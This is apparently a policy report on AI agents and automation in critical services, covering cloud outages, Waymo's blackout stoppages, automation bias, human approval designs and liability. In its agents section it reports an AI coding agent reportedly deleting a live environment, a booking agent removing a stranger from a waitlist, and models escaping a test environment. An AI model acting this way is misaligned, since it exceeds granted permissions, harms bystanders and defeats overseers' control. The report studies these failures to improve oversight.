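Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about another 12. The system that manages AWS's physical servers relied on the database and had lost contact with many servers. When the database came back, the system tried to reconnect to so many of them that its attempts expired before they could finish, which created more work. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Later, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service because new servers hadn't yet received their network settings. This continued until engineers turned off the automatic removals.

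ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside monitoring, reports that the disruption lasted more than 15 hours and affected services including Slack and Snapchat. AWS's support centre switched to another region as designed, but some customers were still locked out because a system that supplied account details began returning incorrect responses. AWS had prepared for that system to stop responding, but not for it to respond incorrectly.

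Cloudflare's outage a month later came closest of the three to an AI failure. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, and a machine-learning model scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. A file lists the traits the model considers. To keep up with new bots, Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in its network. On 18 November 2025, a change to a database's permissions filled the file with duplicates (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally listed about 60 traits, but the faulty version exceeded the software's limit of 200. The software crashed, and visitors to Cloudflare customers' sites saw error pages.

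The failure occurred because the model never received a usable file, not because it made a bad decision. Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so sites that blocked bots would have turned away real visitors. In a hospital, this second kind of failure could be the more dangerous one, because staff would have no warning that the scores had become meaningless.

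Cloudflare needed about three hours to get most traffic flowing again. Only part of the database had changed at first, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, which another provider hosts, went down by coincidence. Most customers couldn't log in to the dashboard where they manage their settings. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) lists questions for organisations that improvised during the outage, such as who approved emergency changes, whether staff had moved work to personal devices, and what the planned fallback will be next time.

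Cloudflare is now checking its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, and adding more switches that can turn off a feature across the whole network. Software that rejected the bad file and kept using the last good one would have stayed up, much as a black-box Simplex monitor falls back on its last safe plan. Such a check matters because automated systems repeat the same step so often. A new file every five minutes adds up to about 105,000 a year, so if one in 100,000 were bad, the network would fail about once a year.

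### Common causes and cascades

The outage caused by CrowdStrike's update was a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables many systems at once because they share a model, vendor or update. At AWS, most of the damage spread by cascade. The loss of the database disabled the server manager, which created a backlog that disrupted the network.

Common causes of failure are easy to miss when each organisation looks only at its own record. Suppose 100 hospitals each have an agent that manages beds, and each agent fails one day in 100. If the failures are independent, about one hospital has a problem on an average day, and its neighbours can take some of its patients. The chance that ten or more agents fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If the failures instead come from a model that all the agents share, all 100 hospitals have a problem on the same day about once every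 100 days. Each hospital has the same number of bad days in both cases, but when the failures are shared, its neighbours can't take its patients.

Besides models, organisations may share training data, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels. Thapa and colleagues warn that a compromise in any of these could affect otherwise unconnected organisations. Failures can also cascade through links that don't appear on a map of physical connections. For example, a water company and a hospital may have separate power supplies but depend on the same cloud region.

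Staged updates, in which a vendor updates one hospital, then ten, then the rest, reduce the risk from a common cause. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had good reason to send their files everywhere quickly, because attackers change their methods quickly. A vendor has no such reason to update a bed-management agent in every hospital in one morning. To reduce the risk from cascades, operators can limit how much an automated system may switch off at a time. AWS is adding such a limit for the equipment that its health checks took out of service.

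### Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic signals. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer.

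The first hours went well, but at about 5 p.m. requests began to arrive much faster than usual, and some cars waited at intersections for replies. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, not all of them at dark signals, and after over 96% of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, reported that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times.

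*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes three cases in which Waymo cars obstructed the fire department. One held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked the road to the substation fire, and firefighters had to move it. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. Most of the incidents people reported to the city happened between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, because the cars still had to get off the streets.

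Asking a person is a reasonable fallback when one driverless car needs help, but a blackout makes hundreds of cars need help at once. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, hardly any cars wait. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait seven and a half minutes. The delay comes from the number of requests, since neither the cars' driving nor the workers' speed has got worse.

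Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and is now adjusting them to its current scale. The checks had worked in smaller outages. The missing safeguard was a test with a whole fleet requesting help at once, or at least an alarm for a surge in requests. Waymo has since added an alarm, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often. This should shorten the queue, but more cars will then cross dark intersections without confirmation.

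There had been a warning on 8 June 2025, when city dispatchers had to call Waymo's hotline five times during an earlier emergency, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. A power cut is one of the milder emergencies San Francisco has to plan for. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake.

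### Agents that went further than anyone intended

In December 2025, part of AWS stopped working after engineers reportedly let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes to it. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, whose report GeekWire summarises, that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. A senior AWS employee called this outage and another involving AI tools small but entirely foreseeable.

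Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the interruption was brief, affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer enquiries. Amazon also denied that a second outage had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the other event had happened elsewhere in the company. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

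The two sides disagree about blame, but in both accounts overly broad access made the outage possible. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems. In its reply, Amazon did not make clear whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. If it did, the comparison with a human engineer is only partly convincing. An engineer with the same access could have deleted it too, but most would hesitate before deleting a live system, and organisations often rely on that hesitation without building an equivalent check into their permissions.

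An Australian case from August 2026 shows an agent's own choices more clearly. A man named Andrew asked the AI agent OpenClaw to book gym classes for him, and it found a way to book much further ahead than the gym allowed. Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) quotes ABC News as reporting that Andrew, fourth on the waiting list for a class, later asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had tested this by removing the person in first place, but it could not put that person back.

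Andrew had asked whether something was possible, and the agent tested it on a stranger. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked the incident to specification gaming, in which a system achieves its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. Andrew wanted a place in the class, but presumably did not want to take someone else's. The removal would have moved him up only one place, so it would not have helped him much.

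A gym's booking system did not stop one customer from cancelling another's reservation, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). Human customers could have exploited the same flaw, but few people would study how a booking system works to get into a fitness class, whereas an agent can do so in minutes. Some hospital and council systems may have stayed safe only because nobody looked for their flaws.

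The OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 also pursued their goal in a way nobody intended, since they were supposed to solve the hacking problems themselves. The safeguard that failed was the isolation of the test environment. Some of OpenAI's usual safeguards were left off, so the test did not reflect normal use, as the Australian Signals Directorate points out. But it does show that an agent's mistakes in a simulation are harmless only if the agent can't get out. OpenAI (2026) brought in outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done. It also arranged for METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from AI, to assess the models' behaviour.

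### The outages of November 2026

Within about a week in November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email, JPMorgan Chase's banking services, Apple, Marriott and a classified network at the US National Security Agency, and the aviation authority halted flights nationwide. Many people suspected AI agents or a cyberattack, but officials and companies denied both. The Los Angeles Times collected their explanations. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect that appeared under heavy load, JPMorgan Chase a software bug, Apple an internal update and the security agency a problem during scheduled maintenance. The aviation authority blamed a data overload and a newly installed router, but its explanation had changed several times, and four days after the halt the transportation secretary said the root cause was still unclear. He also said the authority's new AI tool had played no role.

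Senator Mark Warner suggested that AI may have contributed indirectly to the outages. He argued that AI now finds so many flaws that organisations have to patch them all at once, which strains systems that weren't built for such rapid change. If he is right, the outages could have a common cause even though the organisations used different software and no agent malfunctioned. However, the companies' explanations don't mention urgent security patches, so this is still a hypothesis.

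T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, considered it statistically improbable that so many critical systems would fail together by coincidence. Whether he is right depends on how often large outages normally happen, and nobody in the dispute gave a figure for that. If large outages are independent and average one a week, a week with six or more should occur about once every 32 years. If they average two a week, it should occur about once every 14 months.

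The nearest thing to a published investigation came from Rob Karas, a CISA official, whose team compared that week's network outages with those of the previous 52 weeks. According to MeriTalk (2026), Karas said outages were up "a little bit" but not significantly. Karas acknowledged that the flight halt and the Microsoft failure were big events. The comparison is evidence against a general breakdown, but it doesn't explain the large failures, because the total number of outages can stay nearly flat while a few become much more serious. Without published investigations, these outages can't support a conclusion about AI agents in either direction.

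### How the same failures could reach city and hospital agents

The cases with better evidence can help engineers look for similar weaknesses in agents that run critical services. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Failure mode | Documented case | How it could happen elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | The gym agent removed a stranger from a waiting list | An agent told to find a patient an earlier scan cancels someone else's |
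| Excess permission | Kiro reportedly deleted a live environment; Amazon blames access controls | A security agent with administrator rights rebuilds a server that wards are using |
| False or stale data | AWS's automation relied on an outdated check; Cloudflare's model got a faulty file | A pump agent fills a tank on the basis of an hour-old reading |
| Drift | Waymo's confirmation checks no longer suited the size of its fleet (nearest case) | A demand forecast misses a new housing estate, and the tank runs low |
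| Common-cause failure | One CrowdStrike file crashed more than 8 million computers | A model update makes every clinic's agent refuse the same drug on one morning |
| Cascade | The loss of AWS's database disabled its server manager and then disrupted its network | Isolating a laboratory server delays test results, which keeps patients in emergency beds |
| Lost fallback | Waymo's remote workers and hotline were overloaded together | An agent fails during a storm, and nobody on shift has run the pumps by hand |

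Several of these problems usually occur together. At AWS, stale data started the outage, a cascade spread it and the lack of a recovery procedure prolonged it. Fixing any one of the three would have prevented the outage or made it much shorter.

Drift has the weakest example, because Waymo's growing fleet had outgrown a procedure rather than a model. Gradual failures seldom lead to an investigation. If a prescription agent's error rate rose from 1% to 2% over a year, no service would stop and there would be no particular day to investigate. The absence of drift from outage reports is therefore weak evidence of how common it is.

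### What the investigations leave out

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these reports, because they rarely include how often the same software worked. Waymo's count of 7,000 dark signals is a partial exception, but the company hasn't published how many of those crossings needed confirmation. The size of the CrowdStrike and AWS outages also doesn't show that ordinary automation is more dangerous than AI agents, because ordinary automation runs on far more machines and few agents yet have the authority to cause an outage on that scale.

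Most of the explanations also come from the organisations responsible, which have the best access to the facts but an interest in how the facts look. CrowdStrike hired two outside firms to review its code, and ThousandEyes measured the AWS outage independently, though only from the outside. In San Francisco, Waymo told the regulator that it knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, while SFMTA found at least four incidents in which crews had moved cars and believes the true number is higher. Waymo has claimed confidentiality for its detailed data on stoppages. SFCTA reports that, at a hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car.

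An AI agent's failure is even harder to investigate. CrowdStrike's engineers could trace the crash to one missing value, add a check and state that this failure can't recur. If an agent deletes a live system, its logs may record what it did, but there may be no faulty line of code to correct. Engineers can remove its permission to delete that system, but the reasoning that led to the deletion could cause a different mistake later.

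Near misses hardly appear in the public record. The trouble dispatchers had with Waymo's hotline in June 2025 appears in a footnote to a document the city filed after the December blackout. The Kiro outage became widely known only because employees spoke to a newspaper. If a security agent proposed to isolate an intensive-care server and an analyst refused, there would be no outage and probably no report, even though the proposal might reveal more about the agent than months of routine work. Whether operators must report such events is partly a legal question, but a hospital could start counting them now by logging every action that a person or a fixed limit blocked.

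## Whether human supervision works as a safeguard

Most official advice on AI agents relies on a person who approves the agent's actions or can step in. CISA and its partners, for example, advise operators to limit how far AI actively controls physical equipment without a human in the loop. This safeguard works only if the person notices that a proposed action is wrong and rejects it in time, as when an analyst refuses to let an agent isolate an intensive-care server. Studies of how well people do this, mostly with doctors, give little reason to rely on approval alone.

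### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. People with this bias act on incorrect advice and overlook problems that the machine fails to flag, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students who monitored a simulated flight without help noticed 97% of a set of important events. Students whose automated aid failed to announce the same events noticed only 59%.

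*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews similar experiments with doctors. In one, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In another, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases, including some cancers that the AI missed, with and without AI prompts.

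*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. The table also includes *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, in which clinicians used software that suggested a diagnosis.

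| People and task | Score with good advice or none | Score with bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Least experienced radiologists, mammograms | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Most experienced radiologists, mammograms | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Screening readers, cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Doctors with ChatGPT, errors in half the cases | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Clinicians diagnosing autism | 62.5% | 40.0% |

The ChatGPT result is worse than it looks because the lower score also averages in three cases with good advice. If the doctors did equally well on those, their score on the other three fell by about 23 points.

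These experiments show that people can be misled, but not how often this would happen at work. The radiologists received wrong suggestions far more often than they would from real products, and no patient depended on their answers. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) found a much smaller effect. Pathology specialists estimated the share of tumour cells on 20 slides, first alone and then with an AI's help. Their accuracy improved overall, but about 7% of the time wrong advice turned a correct estimate into an incorrect one. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the errors larger.

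*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested specialists on tasks from their own work. Five of the other nine recruited online workers who earn more by finishing quickly and had little reason to check the advice. This is moderately reassuring for hospitals, but a doctor approving the 500th routine prescription renewal of the week may behave more like the online workers than like a specialist with a difficult case.

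A reviewer can also understand a case correctly and still approve the wrong action. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists with misleading AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, the trainees changed the patient's treatment plan to match the AI's wrong estimate. This is a particular concern with agents, because they usually submit actions for approval.

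People sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Sánchez reviews a trial with 50 American doctors in which GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92% on difficult written cases. Doctors who could consult it scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% scored by doctors without it. Human reviewers can therefore reject some of an agent's correct decisions along with its errors.

### Control rooms and security teams

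There is less evidence about control-room operators. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a simulated formaldehyde plant in which four groups of 23 people responded to alarms, one group with support from an AI system. The researchers wanted to predict from people's behaviour whether they would respond correctly, which might one day help detect when a control-room supervisor is struggling. The participants were mainly chemical engineering students with an average age of 25, so experienced operators might respond differently.

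Evidence about security analysts comes more from their own reports than from counts of their errors. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), analysts ranked overreliance on AI as a bigger concern than its false statements. Most insisted on keeping a person in the loop, but many were willing to adopt the technology anyway because of competitive pressure. The paper proposes an experiment comparing senior and junior analysts under time pressure, with and without a language model.

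*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an agent that investigates alerts. It considers analysts unlikely to accept the agent's output without checking, since one of them has to close each case and answer for the decision. That may be true only at first. According to *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), analysts who used an assistant called CyberAlly began by verifying everything by hand, but as it proved accurate, they came to intervene only when necessary. That is sensible, but it means a closely supervised pilot may overstate how much people will check an agent a year later. The same could happen with the doctors who review renewals in Utah.

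### Alarm fatigue

People who hear too many false alarms start to ignore alarms, which is known as alarm fatigue. A 2014 study of five intensive care units in San Francisco counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Nurses examined about 12,700 of the heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89% were false.

AI can add to the problem. Sánchez reports that in the University of Michigan's test of Epic's sepsis model, about 88% of alerts were false and the model missed two-thirds of cases. Staff would have to respond to about eight alerts to find one patient with sepsis. A nurse who ignored any single alert would usually be right, so just telling nurses to pay more attention is unlikely to work for long.

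One expert in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* suggested training security models to lean towards false positives, because a missed attack is worse than a wasted check. That makes sense for a single alert, but over a whole shift the extra false alarms use up attention that analysts need for real attacks.

An agent's requests for approval can have the same effect as false alarms. If 99 out of 100 are fine, the person reviewing them gets used to clicking "approve". In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If approvals work in a similar way, supervisors will catch a smaller share of an agent's errors as the agent becomes more accurate, though the two together may still make fewer errors overall.

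### Thirty seconds for each approval

If a clinic's agent sends one doctor 120 prescription renewals an hour to approve, the doctor has 30 seconds for each. In that time, the doctor can read little more than the agent's own summary, which will leave out whatever the agent overlooked. Doctors in the ChatGPT trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, though a full diagnosis takes longer than a renewal. If it takes three minutes to check a renewal properly, by reading recent test results and looking for new diagnoses, the clinic would need six doctors to keep up.

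The doctor would see 960 renewals over an eight-hour day. Suppose ten of them are wrong, and a doctor catches 80% of errors with a full check but only 20% at a glance. The clinic could instead have the doctor fully check 160 renewals and let the rest through unchecked.

| How the doctor spends the day | Renewals checked | Errors among them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds on every renewal | 960 | 10 | 2 |
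| 3 minutes each on the riskiest cases | 160 | 7 | 5.6 |
| 3 minutes each on a random sample | 160 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Checking fewer cases catches more errors only if the clinic has a good way to choose them. With these figures, the 160 cases must include more than a quarter of all the errors to catch more than a quick look at every case would. The clinic could use rules to select, for example, patients who take blood thinners or have had a recent hospital stay. Selecting cases by the agent's own confidence is riskier, because that confidence may be highest when the agent has failed to detect that information is missing.

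Rejecting a proposal is often more work than approving it, which can discourage proper checks. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had extracted from company reports. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. Attitudes to AI predicted how well people did better than demographics, and sceptics did better than enthusiasts. A hospital that asks for one click to approve an action and a written explanation to reject it may create the same problem.

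Many people who use agents stop approving individual steps. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so it appears that many had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That can be reasonable for programmers, who can usually undo a bad edit, but it would be much riskier if the agent were changing settings on a hospital's servers.

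### Taking back control

When an agent fails, a person who may not have been following its work closely has to take over. In a 2017 driving-simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control from an automated car in non-emergency conditions. Those drivers could see the road, whereas an operator taking over a water network has to find out how full each tank is, which commands the agent has already sent and why it stopped.

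In the earlier example of a 10-metre tank, an automatic monitor could wait until the water reached 8 metres before closing the valve. If an operator needs ten minutes to understand the situation first, the water could rise 4 metres in that time, so the alarm would have to sound at 4 metres. CISA and its partners advise caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

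More time doesn't help someone who misunderstands the problem. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after the aircraft's speed readings became unreliable. The crew had more than four minutes before the aircraft hit the sea but never realized it had stalled.

### Whether people lose their skills

An operator who rarely works without an agent may also become worse at the job. The most direct evidence comes from a study of four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to detect growths in the bowel, which Zhou (2025) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The study followed 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Over the next three months they used the AI for some patients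 but not others, and the rate among patients examined without it fell to 22.4%.

The study was not randomised, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Zhou points out that it is unclear why all the later patients were examined without AI, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking for growths. The patients also differed, but not every difference would explain the result. The later group had fewer women (55% instead of 62%), which should have raised the detection rate because men are more likely to have adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most dangerous, hardly changed.

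A larger trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted those in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
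|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the improvement among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI. For experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23% after the AI was removed, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss like the one in Poland.

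Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right, because the studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might therefore fade once people work alone again. That would be of little help to a water company whose agent fails during a storm, because its operators, like the Polish doctors, would have been using AI regularly until then.

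### When supervision helps

Supervision can work well when people concentrate on selected cases. A Swedish trial of breast screening, which Sánchez also reviews, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans by risk, so that one radiologist read most scans and two read the riskiest. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, while their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group. A radiologist can check a marked area by looking at it, but checking whether a renewal is safe may require information that the clinic doesn't have.

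Giving reviewers evidence that doesn't come from the agent also helps. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 doctors and six cases, three of which had planted errors in ChatGPT's advice. Half the doctors also saw figures on ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The other models worked from the same written case, though, so they could all give a green light if it left out something important. At a pumping station, an operator could compare the agent's account with a separate gauge. An explanation from the agent is less useful, and Sánchez warns that a persuasive one may increase trust without helping people spot errors.

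The EU's AI Act requires companies to help supervisors "to remain aware" of automation bias, the only psychological bias it names, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). Awareness seems to help. In the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who sorted images of fictitious tissue samples were less influenced by a biased AI after a warning. But AI errors still misled the doctors in Pakistan, who had taken a course on AI. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have reduced the effect.

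Regular practice addresses both slow takeovers and lost skills. A water company could have its operators run the pumps without the agent on a different shift each month, including some in bad weather. It could also test its supervisors, as airports do by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. A clinic could add a few deliberately wrong renewals to the doctor's queue, block them from reaching a pharmacy and count how many the doctor catches. The clinic would then have a measured catch rate instead of the guess of 20% or 80%.

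### Approval, veto and audit

A person can approve an action before it happens, veto it while it is under way or audit it afterwards. The best choice depends partly on what should happen if nobody responds.

| | Approval | Veto | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody responds | The action waits | The action continues | The action has already happened |
| Time for each check | Little if the queue is long | Seconds or minutes | As long as the auditor needs |
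| Main weakness | Approving becomes a habit | Someone has to be watching | Some harm is permanent |
| Suitable case | Renewing a blood thinner | Isolating an office computer | Small changes to green times |

Human approval suits irreversible actions when waiting is fairly safe and requests are few. When those conditions don't hold, requiring approval can itself cause harm, as when Waymo's cars blocked intersections while waiting for remote workers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people rubber-stamp requests when the volume is high, and says that approving every action is impossible for an agent working through a long task. A hospital could instead require approval only for the most important steps, such as disconnecting a clinical server.

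A veto lets an agent act quickly against an attack, but it protects nobody if the analyst is asleep or dealing with another incident. The analyst also needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones. Isolating 40 computers in ten minutes is unusual, but it may be right during a real outbreak. A time limit makes the veto safer, because a mistaken isolation that lapses after 30 minutes will end even if nobody notices the mistake.

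An audit can protect later patients without delaying anyone, though it comes too late for a patient who has already taken the wrong drug. If a doctor spent three minutes on each of 300 randomly chosen renewals, the audit would take 15 hours. Finding no errors would rule out an error rate above about 1%, provided the doctor missed none. The auditor needs a complete record of what the agent did and what information it had at the time. Even with good records, auditing may be getting harder, since the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make frontier models possible to oversee are weakening.

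Prior approval, time to veto and later audits can work together. A clinic whose AI agent renews prescriptions might require a doctor's approval for blood thinners, give its pharmacist an hour to stop any other renewal, and audit a random sample of both groups every month. If the audits find more errors than expected in the renewals a doctor approved, the doctor may need fewer cases or more time for each.

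## Who is answerable when an agent causes harm

A patient harmed by an AI agent's prescription renewal may sue the doctor who approved it, even if the doctor had only 30 seconds to review it. The doctor is only the last of several parties who could have prevented the mistake. As of December 2026, some of these parties are easier to hold legally responsible than others, and several rules written for AI have not yet taken effect.

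### One wrong renewal

Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner apixaban for an irregular heartbeat is admitted to another hospital with a bleeding ulcer, and a doctor there stops the drug. The patient's usual hospital, which uses an AI agent for repeat prescriptions, receives the discharge note as a scanned page. The agent can't read scans, and the medication list it reads still includes apixaban. When it asks what has changed, the patient says only that their heart has been fine. The agent recommends a renewal, a doctor approves it along with 119 others that hour, and two weeks later the patient has a serious bleed.

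| Party | What it controlled | What it knew |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The training of the underlying model and the release of new versions | How the model did on general tests |
| Product vendor | The agent's instructions, tools and rules, and the kinds of document it reads | That the agent skips scans |
| Hospital | Whether to buy the agent, which records to connect and how many renewals each doctor gets | That notes from other hospitals arrive as scans |
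| Supervising doctor | Whether to click "approve" | What the agent's summary contained |
| Regulator | Whether to allow this use, and on what terms | Monthly totals |

Anyone who had both the vendor's information and the hospital's could have predicted this mistake. The doctor had neither, and had no time to look for it. Punishing the doctor would therefore do little to prevent another renewal like this one, but making the vendor and the hospital pay would give them a reason to compare what they know.

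### Whom the patient could sue in the United States

The patient's most direct claim would be for malpractice, which would require showing that the doctor took less care than a reasonable doctor would have. A hospital generally has to pay for the negligence of doctors it employs, and the patient could also argue that the hospital was itself negligent, for example by giving one doctor 120 renewals an hour.

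A claim against the vendor would more likely rest on product liability, the law on defective products and missing warnings. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, explain how a doctor's involvement can change such a claim. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug company that has adequately warned the prescriber doesn't have to warn the patient as well. The same rule may protect an AI developer whose product advises a clinician, although some scholars doubt that a doctor can act as an intermediary for a system whose reasoning is hidden. The protection doesn't apply if the AI advises patients directly, because there is no intermediary.

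The approval step can therefore help the vendor in court even if it does little for patients. If the vendor's manual had warned the hospital about scans, the vendor could argue that it had informed the professionals and that the rest was their responsibility. That argument would be hard to make if the agent had sent the renewal straight to the pharmacy. Etkin and Joralemon do not analyse agents that authorise renewals themselves, because these raise separate questions about who may practise medicine.

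The patient might also sue the model maker. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida ruled, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that a chatbot can count as a product in a claim about defective design, despite disclaimers in the company's terms of service. The ruling came early in the case, which the parties settled in January 2026 before any appeal. It also concerned a company that offered its own chatbot to the public, so it offers little guidance on the liability of a firm that supplies a model to a vendor that sells to a hospital.

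### The moral crumple zone

The doctor is in what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the system and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the mistakes of operators and pilots than on the design of the systems they were using.

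In a later case, an Uber test car with a safety driver killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Federal investigators found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was partly to blame, having looked repeatedly at a phone, but Uber had relied on one person to watch a car that seldom needed help, a task people do badly.

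The doctor who approved the apixaban was paying attention, but many doctors expect to take the blame anyway. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* expected to be liable for following a harmful AI recommendation "because I am the clinician of record". The psychiatrist could find no answer in Jordanian law on whether the hospital or the software company would share the liability. The campaign group Public Citizen similarly argued to Utah's AI office that clinicians remain liable while AI health companies try to avoid equivalent accountability.

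Juries may judge doctors less harshly than this suggests. In a 2021 experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2,000 American adults judged doctors less liable if they had accepted an AI's advice, even when the advice departed from standard care. The experiment dealt with treatment advice in precision medicine, and jurors might feel differently about a doctor who gave 120 approvals in an hour. If the finding does carry over, it creates a different problem, because a doctor who is unsure about a renewal would have a legal reason to approve it, on top of the general tendency to accept what a machine proposes.

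### What Utah's contract settles

State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, so in most places a doctor's name has to be on a prescription renewal. Utah's agreement with Doctronic is an exception. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office must work with the agency that regulates the field to grant such an exception. Here, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which can discipline doctors and act against people who practise without a licence.

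Under the agreement, the division will not enforce its rules on unlawful conduct against Doctronic for using AI to renew prescriptions, as long as the company keeps to the terms. The division also promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled, which removes part of the moral crumple zone. But the promise covers only doctors who do not "interact directly" with a patient or another health care provider. Under a literal reading, a doctor who phoned a patient to check a doubtful answer could lose the protection.

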